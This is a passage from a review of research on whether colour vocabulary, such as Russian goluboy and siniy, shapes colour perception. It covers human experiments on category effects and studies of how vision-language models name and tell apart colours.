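Still, the Moscow result is hard to reconcile with a reliable advantage of more than 100 milliseconds. It fits better with an effect that appears only when people are slow or find the colours difficult. The Moscow participants answered about twice as fast as the Russian speakers in Boston did on near pairs. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes doubt that speed is the whole explanation, because their Russian speakers in Aberdeen were about as slow as people who had shown category effects in other experiments.

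### A boundary that moves

The same researchers also tested how firmly Russian speakers separate the two blues. In Aberdeen, Russian speakers' naming changed more sharply than the controls', going from an even split between the names to 75% agreement in 1.3 steps of the series rather than 2.0. When dark blues appeared more often, though, the controls needed only 0.8 steps, so a sharp change of name does not require two basic words for blue.

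In Moscow, the border between the blues was at 11.5 on a white background, with the colours numbered from dark to light. It moved to 10.9 when people saw more dark shades and to 12.3 when they saw more light ones. On a grey background, the border started at 10.4 and moved towards the dark end in both cases, to 9.9 with more dark shades and 9.2 with more light ones. How often people saw each shade had no reliable effect on the border between *goluboy* and green, but changing the background moved that border too.

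People were also more likely to call a borderline blue *goluboy* if they had just seen a much darker one. Colours on the border between blue and green showed a similar effect.

These shifts matter because an experimenter usually measures the boundary in a separate naming task, where the colours appear in a different mixture and order. The Russian speakers' boundary was at about position 8.7 in Boston and 12.4 in Aberdeen, counting from the light end. That gap of nearly four steps is almost the width of a far pair. If the boundary moves even half that distance between naming and matching, the experimenter will put some pairs in the wrong group, and a real category effect will look smaller than it is.

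### Evidence from other languages

Mongolian also has two words for blue, *qinker* for lighter shades and *huhe* for darker ones, but one word for green, while Mandarin Chinese has one word for blue and one for green. He, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Language and Color Perception*, compared 32 speakers of each language, all undergraduates at the same university in Inner Mongolia. Each display was a ring of 12 squares, 11 of one colour and one of another, and people pressed a key to show which half contained the odd one.

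For blues, Mongolian speakers took 849 milliseconds when the two colours had different Mongolian names and 913 when they shared a name. For greens, where Mongolian has only one word, the corresponding times were 810 and 806. Chinese speakers showed no advantage for either colour, with times of 852 and 838 for the blues and 763 and 752 for the greens. The three-way interaction among language, colour and category was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

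The greens are a useful control, because a general difference in speed or motivation should affect them too. Mongolian speakers were about 50 milliseconds slower than Chinese speakers on the greens. On the blues, they were 3 milliseconds faster across the boundary and 75 slower within a category. With the greens as a rough baseline, that looks like a gain of about 53 milliseconds across the boundary and a loss of about 25 within a category. Individual times varied too much for the exact split to be reliable.

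He and colleagues then tested 40 Mongolian speakers and excluded four from the analysis. The rest had an advantage of 55 milliseconds without a second task and 54 while remembering grids, but no significant advantage while remembering colour words. This agrees closely with Winawer and colleagues' result. However, the study used only four blues, so only one pair crossed the boundary, and the researchers spaced the blues using CIELAB. The Chinese speakers' results suggest that this pair was not easier for everyone, but tests with more blues would show whether the advantage follows the boundary.

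Korean has a word for blue-green between its words for green and blue. Roberson, Hanley and Pak found in 2009 that English and Korean speakers had the same discrimination thresholds. *Color categories and color appearance* reports that thresholds stayed roughly constant from blue to green, and that a category effect appeared only when the researchers made the task harder by moving the two colours apart on the screen. The difference in vocabulary therefore seems to affect how people compare colours but not their thresholds.

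Wakui (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison*, reports a newer positive result from comparing speakers of English with speakers of Otjihimba, the language of the Himba of Namibia. When researchers first tested Otjihimba speakers, the language had five basic colour terms, including one for both blue and green. Those tests relied on short-term memory, which encourages people to name the colours, so Wakui used visual search instead.

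The largest comparison found no significant difference in how accurately or quickly speakers of languages with one word for blue and speakers of languages with two could tell blues apart. In *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination*, Vanek, Hilton and colleagues (2025) tested 3,912 people with 80 native languages, 16 of which, including Greek, Turkish, Thai and Ukrainian, have separate words for lighter and darker blues. In their game, people saw a three-by-three grid of blue tiles with the middle tile missing and quickly chose which of two blues completed it.

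Because the study covers so many languages, its results depend much less on the peculiarities of one group of Russian or Mongolian speakers. If having two words for blue gave everyone a large advantage on ordinary colour tasks, the study should have had a good chance of finding it. However, only 16 of the languages had the extra word, so the 3,912 participants can't each be counted as an independent test of vocabulary.

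The study has so far appeared only as a conference abstract, which gives no effect sizes or margins of error, so it is unclear how small an effect the data can exclude. The abstract mentions no naming test, and sixteen languages are unlikely to divide the blues at exactly the same point, so a single boundary for all of them would put many pairs in the wrong group. The task may also have been too easy, since the Russian advantage appeared only for near pairs. Choosing a tile to complete a pattern differs from finding an identical colour, because people may rely on how the surrounding tiles change from one to the next. The game also had no verbal interference, so it could not show whether people were using names.

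### Brain responses to two blues

Reaction times include the time taken both to see a colour and to decide on a response. In *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) looked for a difference before the decision by recording electrical activity from the scalp. They tested Greek speakers, who call light blue *ghalazio* and dark blue *ble*, and English speakers.

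People looked for squares among circles in a stream of coloured shapes, so colour was irrelevant to their task. Most of the circles were one shade, such as dark blue, and a few were another, such as light blue. About 150 to 240 milliseconds after a rare shade appears, the electrical signal at the back of the head is usually more negative than it is after the common shade. The researchers took this difference, called the visual mismatch negativity, as a sign that the brain had detected the change automatically.

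Greek speakers had a larger mismatch response to changes between blues than to changes between greens, for which Greek has one word. English speakers showed no such difference. Both groups saw the same colours, so uneven spacing between the colours could not alone explain the difference between the groups. But *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* describes an objection by Clifford and colleagues that the English speakers' brain responses suggested they were paying more attention. The estimate of the effect was also imprecise, at about 11% of the relevant variation with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 27%.

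In *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) closely repeated the experiment with 27 Russian speakers, using the same colours. They found no reliable difference between the responses to blue and green. The Bayes factor was 0.301, meaning the results were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In a separate naming test with 76 Russian speakers, 81% called the darker blue *siniy* or dark *siniy*, and most called the lighter one *goluboy* or a related name, so the two blues did fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

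Two further experiments suggest why the response might differ between colours for reasons unrelated to words. The first, with 36 English speakers, compared blues and greens with pairs that have different basic names in English, such as pink and red, or yellow and brown. The pairs with different names did not produce a larger response, although as many people called the intended brown "green" as "brown". In the second, 25 people saw reds and greens. A change of hue alone produced no reliable response (Bayes factor 0.197), while a change in luminance contrast, the difference in brightness between the shape and its background, produced a clear one (Bayes factor 10.059).

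Martinovic, Delov and colleagues conclude that the mismatch response mostly reflects how the visual system adapts to contrast. When someone sees the same shade repeatedly, the response to it weakens, so a shade with different contrast produces a larger one. This leaves much less reason to treat the mismatch response as a measure of colour categories.

Adaptation alone does not explain why the Greek and English groups differed, since it should affect both. The uncertainty of the original estimate may be enough to explain the difference. The replication tested no English speakers on the Greek colours, and its mismatch response was small overall, which made a difference between blue and green harder to detect. Even with these limits, the Greek result can no longer support a claim that words alter the early stages of vision. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep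 neural network*, published a few months before the replication, had used the Greek result to check its simulated brain responses, so that check is now less convincing.

### What else differs between the groups

Researchers cannot randomly assign people a native language, so groups of speakers may differ in other ways too. The Russian speakers in Boston had learned a second language and, as Winawer and colleagues suggest, may have had less experience with computers and experiments. Control colours and second tasks can help rule out some of these differences as explanations. For example, general slowness does not readily explain why Mongolian speakers showed a category effect for blues but not for greens.

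A difference in experience that follows the same boundary as the words is harder to rule out. Suppose children in one country wear light blue at one school and dark blue at another, and learn to tell the uniforms apart. They would practise distinguishing the two blues as well as naming them. Comparing them with children elsewhere could not separate the effect of the words from that of the practice. He and colleagues accept that culture and non-verbal experience may affect category effects. Testing students at one university makes their current surroundings more alike, but their homes and earlier schooling may still have differed.

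Speaking several languages could instead hide a real effect, because a Russian speaker who uses English every day may rely less on *goluboy* and *siniy*. Some of the Aberdeen participants spoke Lithuanian, which has its own basic word for light blue, while Estonian and Latvian do not.

Differences between screens matter most when groups take part in different places. A laboratory can show everyone the same calibrated colours, as the Boston and Aberdeen studies did within each experiment. If people play a colour game on their own devices, two blues that are clearly different on one screen may look nearly the same on another. Random variation between screens makes an effect harder to detect, and if phones or screen settings differ between countries, that difference could create a false effect.

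The groups may also approach the task differently. Winawer and colleagues mixed near and far pairs, while the later experiments used only near ones. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes suggest that the easy far pairs may have made the near pairs seem harder, which could have led Russian speakers to pay more attention to the colour names. They doubt that category effects depend on such a mixture, because other experiments have found them at boundaries between hues with near pairs alone.

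## What happens when words are blocked, supplied or taught

An experimenter can change how much words matter in a task instead of comparing languages. The usual methods are to keep a person's inner speech busy, to play a colour name before the colours appear, or to teach people to divide a range of colours that they have always called by one name. Differences in culture and schooling matter much less in these experiments, because researchers can compare the same people under different conditions or assign people to conditions at random. However, these methods often change effort, attention or practice as well.

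### Keeping inner speech busy

Rehearsing digits removed the Russian speakers' advantage in Winawer and colleagues' experiment, but this is only one of several very different tasks called "verbal interference". Perry and Lupyan list studies in which people rehearsed digits, repeated "a, b, c", alternated between months and days, judged rhymes, or repeated a text while listening to it. A memory test can check how well someone rehearsed digits, but not how well they repeated "a, b, c". The non-verbal control tasks vary just as much, from remembering patterns to tapping a foot.

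A poorly matched control can produce a false result. Newton and de Villiers found that a verbal task, but not a non-verbal one, made people worse at judging what someone else wrongly believed. When Dungan and Saxe matched the two tasks better for difficulty, both impaired those judgements to a similar degree.

The choice of words may matter too. In a tracking experiment that Sun, Gao and Zhang presented at *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision (APCV), 2019* (2019), memorising eight digits, as the Russian speakers had done, left the category effect intact, while memorising colour words reduced it. Perhaps digits occupy inner speech in general, while colour words compete directly with the names of the colours on the screen. But someone holding "red" in mind may also pay more attention to red things, so memorising colour words could supply names as well as block them. A comparison with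 other words, such as animal names, would help to separate these explanations.

People may still be using words even when verbal interference has no effect. In *Memory representations in a cross-modal matching task*, people matched objects across sight and touch, and a second, verbal task did not affect their performance. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about thinking in words were faster, which the researchers took as evidence of a verbal code. But they were faster in every condition, including with verbal interference, so they may just have been faster in general.

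Perry and Lupyan recommend instead passing a weak electric current through the scalp to raise or lower activity in language areas without a second task. In 2012, Lupyan and colleagues reported that lowering activity in Broca's area, a region involved in speech, made people worse at forming categories based on a single feature, such as being green. This is a different skill from telling two greens apart. When Perry and Lupyan wrote their review, nobody had directly compared this method with verbal interference.

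Brain damage can permanently take away the ability to name colours. Wakui and colleagues describe a patient, LEW, who could hardly name colours or sort them into categories. When LEW had to pick the odd one out, he still chose by category rather than by how different the colours looked. He also remembered colours better when the wrong option came from another category. Silent naming therefore cannot explain every category effect. Wakui and colleagues suggest that learning colour words may help to build categories in the brain that no longer depend on language. If so, experiments that block words in adults would miss much of the effect that learning those words had earlier.

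### The right half of the visual field

In most people, language depends mainly on the left half of the brain, which directly receives what they see to the right of where they are looking. Gilbert, Regier, Kay and Ivry reasoned that colour names should therefore affect judgements more on the right. *Words help us see and talk* (2006), a university press release, describes their experiment, in which students searched a ring of squares for the odd one out. He and colleagues later used the same kind of search with Mongolian and Chinese speakers. The students were faster when the odd square's colour had a different name from the rest, such as a blue among greens, but only when that square was on the right. The researchers also tested a patient whose brain halves had been surgically separated, and reported that the results supported their hypothesis.

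In a second experiment, a verbal task removed the advantage on the right but a spatial task did not, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. The same colours appeared on both sides, so if a blue and a green simply looked further apart than two greens, the advantage should have appeared on the left as well.

The difference between the two sides of the visual field has not replicated well. In *Is there a lateralized category effect for color?*, Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2011) ran ten versions of two original experiments with 230 people who did not know the hypothesis. They carefully controlled the colours on the screen and measured the category borders with a naming test. People were faster when the colours belonged to different categories, but by the same amount on both sides.

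In 2011, Brown, Lindsey and Guckes also found no difference between the sides, using displays too brief for people to move their eyes. Brederoo and colleagues failed to reproduce the difference in 2019, in a set of nine replications of visual-field effects. Wakui and colleagues found no difference in their searches either, though they did not control eye movements.

However, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Electrophysiological evidence for the left-lateralized effect of language on preattentive categorical perception*, reported that an early brain response, the visual mismatch negativity, fitted the original finding. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues later traced the visual mismatch negativity mostly to contrast adaptation, so this result is weaker support than it seemed.

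Constable and Becker (2017), in *Right away*, tracked people's eyes and found an early category effect linked to the left half of the brain and a later one linked to the right. The later effect appeared only when people had trouble finding the odd square. Averaging the two made the effect look equal on both sides. This could explain why experiments of different difficulty disagree, but it also makes the original prediction harder to test, because almost any balance between left and right would fit it.

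Witzel and Gegenfurtner's results do not count against the category effect itself. A name could still affect both sides, since the halves of a healthy brain exchange information. But without a reliable difference between left and right, the ring experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether language causes the effect.

### False effects from uneven spacing

Suppose people find an odd colour faster the more it differs from the rest, and their average time is 400 + 3,000/*d* milliseconds, where *d* is how different the colours look. An experimenter picks two pairs of colours, one of two greens and one of a blue and a green. A colour space puts the colours in each pair 6 units apart, but it is slightly wrong, and the blue and green are really 7 units apart. People will take 900 milliseconds for the two greens and 829 for the blue and green. The 71-millisecond difference looks like a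 category effect, even though colour names did not cause it. For comparison, the Mongolian speakers' advantage across their two blues was 64 milliseconds.

Winawer and Witthoft (2014) describe one way round this problem. They predict performance with a model that has no colour categories, and attribute to categories only what the model leaves unexplained. In the example, the model would account for 71 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond advantage, leaving 29 for categories to explain if the model is right.

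Even when researchers space colours by measured thresholds, the colours may not be equally easy to find. *Color Channels, Not Color Appearance or Color Categories, Guide Visual Search* reports that people found pale reddish targets hundreds of milliseconds faster than pale purplish ones, although the researchers had matched how different each target looked from its surroundings. The advantage did not correspond to the word "pink", since people were slow to find many pinks. A researcher who had tested only a few colours could easily have mistaken this advantage for an effect of the word.

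Another solution is to show the same colours to people who name them differently. Wakui and colleagues did this with Otjihimba, which has a border between *serandu* (roughly red) and *burou* (roughly blue) in a region where English has several names, including "purple" and "pink". The two colours in every pair should therefore have had different names in English, but only some pairs had different names in Otjihimba.

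The 43 Otjihimba speakers took 803 milliseconds when the colours had different Otjihimba names and 850 when they shared one. The 43 English speakers took 550 and 566. Names should not have given the English speakers an advantage, so their 16-millisecond difference is a rough estimate of the effect of uneven spacing. Subtracting it leaves about 31 of the Otjihimba speakers' 47 milliseconds. Because the Otjihimba speakers were slower overall, the researchers also compared nine people from each group who had similar speeds. The Otjihimba speakers still had the larger advantage, 36 milliseconds against 8, but nine people is a small group. The researchers also did not check what their own English speakers called the colours.

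*Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* applied the same idea within one language. Forder, He and Franklin used a green, a blue and a colour in between that some English speakers call green and others blue. Neighbouring colours were three just-noticeable differences apart, as measured in other people. The step from the middle colour to blue crossed the green-blue border for people who called the middle colour green, but not for those who called it blue. Combining the two groups should therefore largely cancel out any unevenness in the spacing.

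The researchers recorded brain activity in 30 people who were watching a dot and did not need to attend to the colours. A change of colour category affected the response 94 to 104 milliseconds after the colours appeared, early enough to suggest a visual effect. But the effect occurred only in the lower half of the visual field, and it was no longer significant when the researchers widened the time window to 80 to 120 milliseconds.

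The researchers had expected a stronger effect in the lower half of the visual field, which counts in the finding's favour. Still, they ran 12 tests, covering six parts of the brain response in each half of the visual field. If those tests were independent and no effect existed, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be about 46%. The early effect was also no larger in people who named the middle colour more consistently, although a later response over the front of the head, at 220 to 260 milliseconds, did vary with consistency. The researchers call the early evidence tentative, and add that differences in people's eyes might affect both how they name colours and how their brains respond.

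### Supplying a name

Experimenters can also make a colour name more active instead of blocking it. Wakui and colleagues describe an experiment by Forder and Lupyan (2019) in which people had to find one colour among three others. People were more accurate when that colour was across a colour border from the others, such as a green among blues, but only after hearing a colour name such as "green".

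The improvement is easier to interpret than a difference in reaction time, because people got more answers right. If the name had only made them readier to answer, accuracy would not necessarily have improved. But a name can also act as a hint. Someone who has just heard "green" knows what to look for, so the name may have directed attention without making the green look any different.

*Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects* found that colour words also affect whether people detect colours suppressed from awareness. This makes it less likely that people are deliberately comparing names, although a word could still prepare them for a particular colour. The paper also reviews brain scans that showed changes in colour areas of the visual cortex when people named colours. Studies in which people only looked at the colours found no such changes.

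Putting something into words can also make people worse at recognising it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber's face. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had done an unrelated verbal task. In another experiment, describing a colour made people worse at recognising it later.

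Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the robbery experiment in many laboratories as a *Registered Replication Report*, with a plan fixed in advance. Describing the robber reduced correct choices by 4 percentage points when people did it straight after the video and then waited before the line-up. The reduction was 16 points when they waited 20 minutes before describing him and then saw the line-up. Xie and Alanwar also conclude that the effect replicates and that its size depends on timing.

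Because the order of the tasks changed, people in the condition with the larger effect described an older memory and saw the line-up sooner after describing it. They may have relied more on their words because their memory of the face had faded, because they had just described it, or both. They gave the description after the robber had left the screen, so it cannot have changed how he looked to them at the time. The laboratories tested faces, not colours, so the replication did not measure how strongly a description affects memory for a shade.

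### Teaching a new border

Özgen and Davies (2002) taught people a new border in the middle of an existing colour category. Afterwards, people showed a category effect at the new border when they judged whether two colours shown one after the other were the same. This design doesn't require comparing speakers of different languages, and the new border need not coincide with a natural border in the visual system. But people had to remember the first colour, and they could have remembered it by its new category.

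Grandison, Sowden and colleagues (2016), in *Chromatic Perceptual Learning but No Category Effects without Linguistic Input*, used nearly the same training but tested discrimination thresholds instead. Over three days and a short refresher, 24 people each made about 3,300 choices on average, sorting greens into two groups and learning from feedback where the border was. The researchers then briefly showed them circles made of two slightly different colours and asked which way the line between the halves tilted. People could do this without naming or remembering either colour.

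Trained people had lower thresholds for greens than 25 untrained people, but their thresholds were no lower at the new border than on either side of it, so the training had improved their colour vision without making it categorical. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory predicts that sensitivity is greatest near a border once a network has fully adapted to its categories. Either this training was too short for full adaptation or it changed a later stage of processing.

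Early colour vision can change with practice. In another of the experiments, 15 people practised the threshold task itself for eight days with one colour in one part of the visual field. They improved with that colour in that part, but not with a distant hue or elsewhere. Cells in early visual areas respond only to small regions of the visual field, so this pattern suggests that the learning took place in those areas.

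When Grandison and colleagues gave trained people a target-detection task with larger colour differences, a category effect began to emerge. They attribute it to language in the left half of the brain, an argument that relies partly on the disputed difference between left and right. The training used only screen positions and arrow keys, without names for the two kinds of green, though people may have made up their own. The title suggests that language was necessary, but the experiment cannot establish this because it did not compare training with and without names.

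Other training studies did supply names, so their effects could have come from the names, the practice or both. Clifford and colleagues taught people new terms for colours and found a category effect in brain activity only after 350 milliseconds, when people were probably already evaluating what they had seen. An imaging study found more grey matter in early visual areas after two hours of colour training over three days.

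Stevan Harnad's group has looked for similar effects outside colour. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues taught people to sort drawings of fish into "kailfish" and "limfish", which differed in features such as the shape of the tail or mouth. Each person made 200 choices with feedback, and about 40% learned the difference. Before and after training, participants rated how different the two fish in a pair looked, on a scale from 1 to 9.

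After training, people who had learned the categories rated fish of different kinds 1.5 points further apart and fish of the same kind 1.2 points closer together. People who had not learned them rated fish of different kinds only about 0.45 points further apart, and the change in their ratings for fish of the same kind was close to zero. Successful learners also had a larger brain response 80 to 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared, and those whose response increased more tended to show stronger category effects.

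Since everyone had the same number of trials, practice or familiarity alone cannot explain the difference. But the researchers did not choose at random who would learn. People who noticed the important fin may have been more attentive throughout, and once they knew it mattered, they would look at it sooner. Participants also rated the fish from memory, one after the other, and may have used what they knew about the categories. Everyone saw the same two names, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of naming from that of sorting.

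Harnad's group had earlier found similar changes with textures whose distinguishing features were hard to put into words. This suggests that describing the features in words matters less, although people can name a category without being able to describe it. In 2007 Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland reported that giving people names for new categories helped them learn to sort, even when the names added no information. A direct test of the effect of names would teach one group with names and another without, train both until they sorted equally well, and then compare their discrimination.

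### Perception or judgement?

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in a 2016 review that thought and language do not change what people see. According to this view, a colour word may direct attention before someone sees a colour, or affect memory and decisions afterwards, but the perception stays the same. A person who knows that two greens are "the same colour" may rate them as more similar even if they look as they did before.

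Wakui and colleagues apply this to colour. If two colour differences are equal to the eye, it seems contradictory to claim that one also looks larger. They resolve the contradiction by drawing on Kay and Kempton's suggestion that people can compare colours either by how they look or by category, so the two differences can be equal in one comparison and unequal in the other. But accepting this explanation means accepting much of Firestone and Scholl's point, because people may be choosing between two kinds of information rather than seeing the colours differently.

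Deliberate naming is also unlikely because people see 12 squares and answer in about a second, which leaves no time to name the squares one by one. But an automatic category judgement could still influence the decision. Early brain responses are not conclusive either. Attention affects the response at around 100 milliseconds, and Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues question whether any part of the brain's electrical response is free of influence from later stages.

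Threshold tasks support Firestone and Scholl more clearly. If names changed the colours people saw, people should be able to detect smaller differences at category borders than elsewhere, but neither Korean speakers nor Grandison and colleagues' trained participants showed this. Category effects are also missing from some tasks with larger differences, such as judging the average colour of a group or seeing how coloured dots line up. In tracking studies by Sun and colleagues, an effect sometimes appeared when the targets came from two colour categories, but not when they all came from one. A general change in how colours look should not depend so much on the task.

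Language could still affect how well people perform tasks involving colour. The chapter *Categorization and categorical perception* distinguishes changes in how colours look from changes in how quickly or accurately people discriminate and remember them. For example, a name might help someone find a green shirt among blue ones even if it doesn't make the shirt look greener. The evidence is stronger for effects on performance than on appearance.

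### Controls that the human experiments need

Naming tests should use the colours from the main task, and the border between colour names should be measured separately for each person. Forder, He and Franklin showed people each of their three colours 25 times in a naming test. They ran it after the brain recording so that it could not prompt people to think about names beforehand. They used thresholds measured in other people because earlier work suggested that too much familiarity with the colours weakens category effects. Studies that space colours by thresholds should also include a comparison group that sees the same colours but has a different border.

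An experiment that uses a verbal task to block words also needs a non-verbal task of equal difficulty for comparison. Both interfering tasks need to be scored, since people can keep up their performance on the colour task by neglecting the other task. When an experiment supplies colour names, including trials with no word, an unrelated word and the wrong colour name helps to explain any effect. If "green" helps people find a green more than an unrelated word does, the benefit is not just general alertness. If "blue" makes them worse at finding a green, the word may be guiding attention.

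Training studies need a test before training and a comparison group that sees the same colours equally often without learning the category border. Even without training, people may learn during the test. Wakui and colleagues checked this by comparing the first block of trials with later ones. People got faster, but the category effect was present in the first block and did not grow reliably.

An experiment on perception needs at least one task in which category names do not help. Grandison and colleagues' tilted line is a good example, because people cannot work out which way the line leans by calling both halves of the circle "green".

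## How vision-language models name and compare colours

Before testing a vision-language model for a category effect, a researcher needs to know where its colour names change and how well it tells similar colours apart. If the model gives the same blue a different name each time, it has no clear category boundary. The comparison task must also be hard enough to produce some errors, because a model that matched every pair of blues correctly would show no category effect, even if colour names influenced its comparisons.

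### Consistent names for 957 colours

For *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Alexandra Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked six models for a one-word name for each of the 330 colour chips from Berlin and Kay's research. On 111 chips with well-established names, the models agreed with people 83% to 100% of the time. For the full set, the researchers compared the models with two computer simulations of human naming, and agreement fell to between 64% and 83%. The simulations may be wrong about ambiguous colours, which could explain part of the drop.

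People also name duller colours less consistently. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people to name 18 reds, yellows and greens in Kazakh, Russian or English. For highly saturated colours, 74% of the names matched the researchers' assigned hue, compared with only 25% for weakly saturated ones. Calling a pale red "pink" counted as a mismatch, so a low score does not always mean that people were confused.

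In their main experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed the models 957 plain squares of colour and asked them to name each colour 100 times, allowing names of more than one word. The models had 21 English names in common, which made up about two-thirds of the answers. These were the eleven basic terms and ten others, such as "teal", "lavender" and "beige". They accounted for more than 88% of the answers from GLM4.1V and MiniCPM, but only about half of those from Qwen2.5 and JanusPro. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Researchers who want an English condition with no border between the blues therefore cannot assume that Qwen2.5 will provide one.

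Models with larger vocabularies were often less consistent. GLM4.1V had 24 names for which there was at least one colour that it gave that name in all 100 answers, and Qwen2.5 had two such names. Each model ran at its own default temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its next word, and this may explain some of the difference. Where a model's word probabilities are available, a researcher can avoid this problem by finding the colour at which two names are equally likely.

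Qwen2.5's colour names also depended more on lightness than those of the other five models. For the 21 shared names, the researchers measured how much information a colour's hue, saturation and brightness gave about the name a model would choose. Brightness supplied 31% of the total for Qwen2.5 and 14% to 16% for the others. *Goluboy* and *siniy* differ largely in lightness, so a model that names colours mainly by hue might separate them poorly.

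Models may name colours differently in photographs than on flat squares. Qwen2.5 used the shared names in 90% of its answers when the same 957 colours appeared on computer-generated objects, compared with 55% when they appeared on squares. Another model, InternVL3, added words such as "light" or "dark" to 54% of its colour names for sofas but only 6% of those for cubes. A boundary between colour names measured on squares could therefore be in the wrong place for cars or shirts.

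### Do models use both Russian blues?

Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeated the naming test in nine more languages. The models shared 22 names in Chinese, 13 in Spanish, eight in Russian and six each in French, Japanese and Korean. A name counts as shared only if every model used it, which is why the Italian list includes *azzurro* (light blue) but not the ordinary words for red and green, even though green was the colour the models mentioned most often in Italian.

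Blue was the most common colour in the Russian answers. However, the frequency table puts all blues under one English heading, so it does not show how often the models chose *siniy* or *goluboy*.

In an earlier experiment without images, GPT-4 did distinguish *siniy* from *goluboy*. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave the model hex codes, strings such as #0000FF that specify amounts of red, green and blue. GPT-4 first listed 15 basic colour names in Russian, then chose one for each of 330 codes. Its usual answer was *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33. Among 51 Russian speakers who saw the colours and chose from the same list, the usual answer was *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26.

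GPT-4 therefore used both words, and for different colours. The two names together covered about as many colours as they did for people, which suggests that GPT-4's border between them was nearer the dark end than the human one. Using the human border to test a model like this would put some pairs of blues in the wrong group. GPT-4 was also given only colour codes, so it may have learned which words go with which codes without being able to name the same blues in an image.

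### The language model's part in naming

Several models in the InternVL family use the same vision encoder with different language models, so comparing them is a way to separate naming from vision. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared versions with 1, 2, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The 21 shared names made up 73% of the smallest version's answers, 60% of the 8-billion version's and 79% of the largest version's. "Brown" made up 10% of the smallest version's answers but only 3% of the 8-billion version's.

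If the encoder sends the same vectors to each language model, these differences must arise after the encoder. But developers can continue to train an encoder together with the language model, so two copies of it could produce different vectors. The experiment also measured only which names the models chose. A model that calls more colours "brown" could be just as good at telling two browns apart.

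Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of skills with ColorBench, a set of more than 1,400 questions that test colour perception, colour reasoning and whether models still answer correctly when an image's colours change. The Decoder's *Researchers introduce ColorBench to test color understanding in vision language models* reports that scores depended more on the size of the language model than on that of the vision encoder. However, most of the encoders had between 300 and 400 million parameters, so the comparison could show little about the effect of using a larger one.

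GPT-4o's score on ColorBench for coping with changed colours rose from 46.2% to 69.9% when it reasoned step by step in writing. Writing text can therefore change a visual answer, but the text may have helped for reasons unrelated to colour names. Because ColorBench's questions are multiple choice, they also cannot show where a model would switch from one colour name to another if it chose the names itself.

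### Telling similar colours apart

*VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) describes an early test in which two models judged whether pairs of colours were the same. Both were sensitive to differences from red but much less sensitive to differences from green.

*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* reports more than 68,000 trials with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models picked out the odd colour, judged whether two colours were the same, and matched colours in sets of three. The 2000 version of ΔE, a measure of colour difference designed for human vision, predicted their performance better than the distance between pixel values did.

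When lightness was constant, ΔE explained the models' sensitivity so well that the researchers found no important pattern left over. A strong category effect should have made the models more sensitive at the borders between colour names than ΔE predicts. This is some evidence against large effects at borders between hues, such as green and blue, although an analysis of so many colours at once could miss a narrow peak in sensitivity at one border.

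When lightness also varied, the models departed systematically from ΔE. This is a reason to space a series of lighter and darker blues by the model's own discrimination thresholds.

The researchers conclude that this human-like spacing came from the people who produced the training data, but the experiments show the resemblance more clearly than its cause. The spacing was largely absent from the first stage of Qwen3-VL, which followed pixel values closely. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) tests encoders on their own by measuring how far the colours an encoder treats as alike overlap with those that people cannot tell apart.

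Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, tested eight models, including three leading commercial ones from April 2026. One task gave the models three colour patches, A, B and C, and asked whether A differed more from B or from C. The researchers calculated the correct answers with the 2000 version of ΔE and used only sets in which the two differences were at least 4 units apart.

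Guessing would score 0.50. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92, while Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-4.5V each scored 0.88. The four Qwen3-VL models scored between 0.75 and 0.79, which Yue and colleagues describe as a plateau specific to that family. But each model answered only 24 questions, so the best got 22 right and the worst 18. The margins of error overlap widely, and the whole task used one prompt, so a different wording might have changed the order.

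A test for category effects would need many more trials. A researcher needs about 200 independent trials for each type of pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% correct at the usual 0.05 threshold. Repeating the same 24 images would not help much, because Yue and colleagues set the temperature to zero, where the model would usually give the same answer again.

### When names and choices come apart

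Yue and colleagues also tested whether models gave a colour the same name under different lighting. They took eight colours from the ColorChecker, a standard chart that photographers use, and simulated each under five kinds of light, from yellowish to bluish. The models chose from the eleven basic English colour names.

On average, a model gave its most common name for a colour in 68% to 85% of the versions. A model that repeats the same wrong name also counts as consistent by this measure, and the smallest Qwen3-VL model called almost every warm-toned patch "brown". Under neutral daylight, each model gave the expected name for only two or three of the eight colours. For those colours alone, seven of the eight models were equally consistent.

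The low naming scores may partly reflect the answer key. Yue and colleagues assigned each patch the name whose reference colour was nearest in CIELAB, rather than asking people to name it. Nearly every model's answers differed from the key on the yellow, purple and brown patches, which could mean that either the models or the key was wrong. The right name is also hard to determine under coloured light, because a person who sees a single patch cannot tell whether it is a white surface in yellow light or a yellowish surface in white light.

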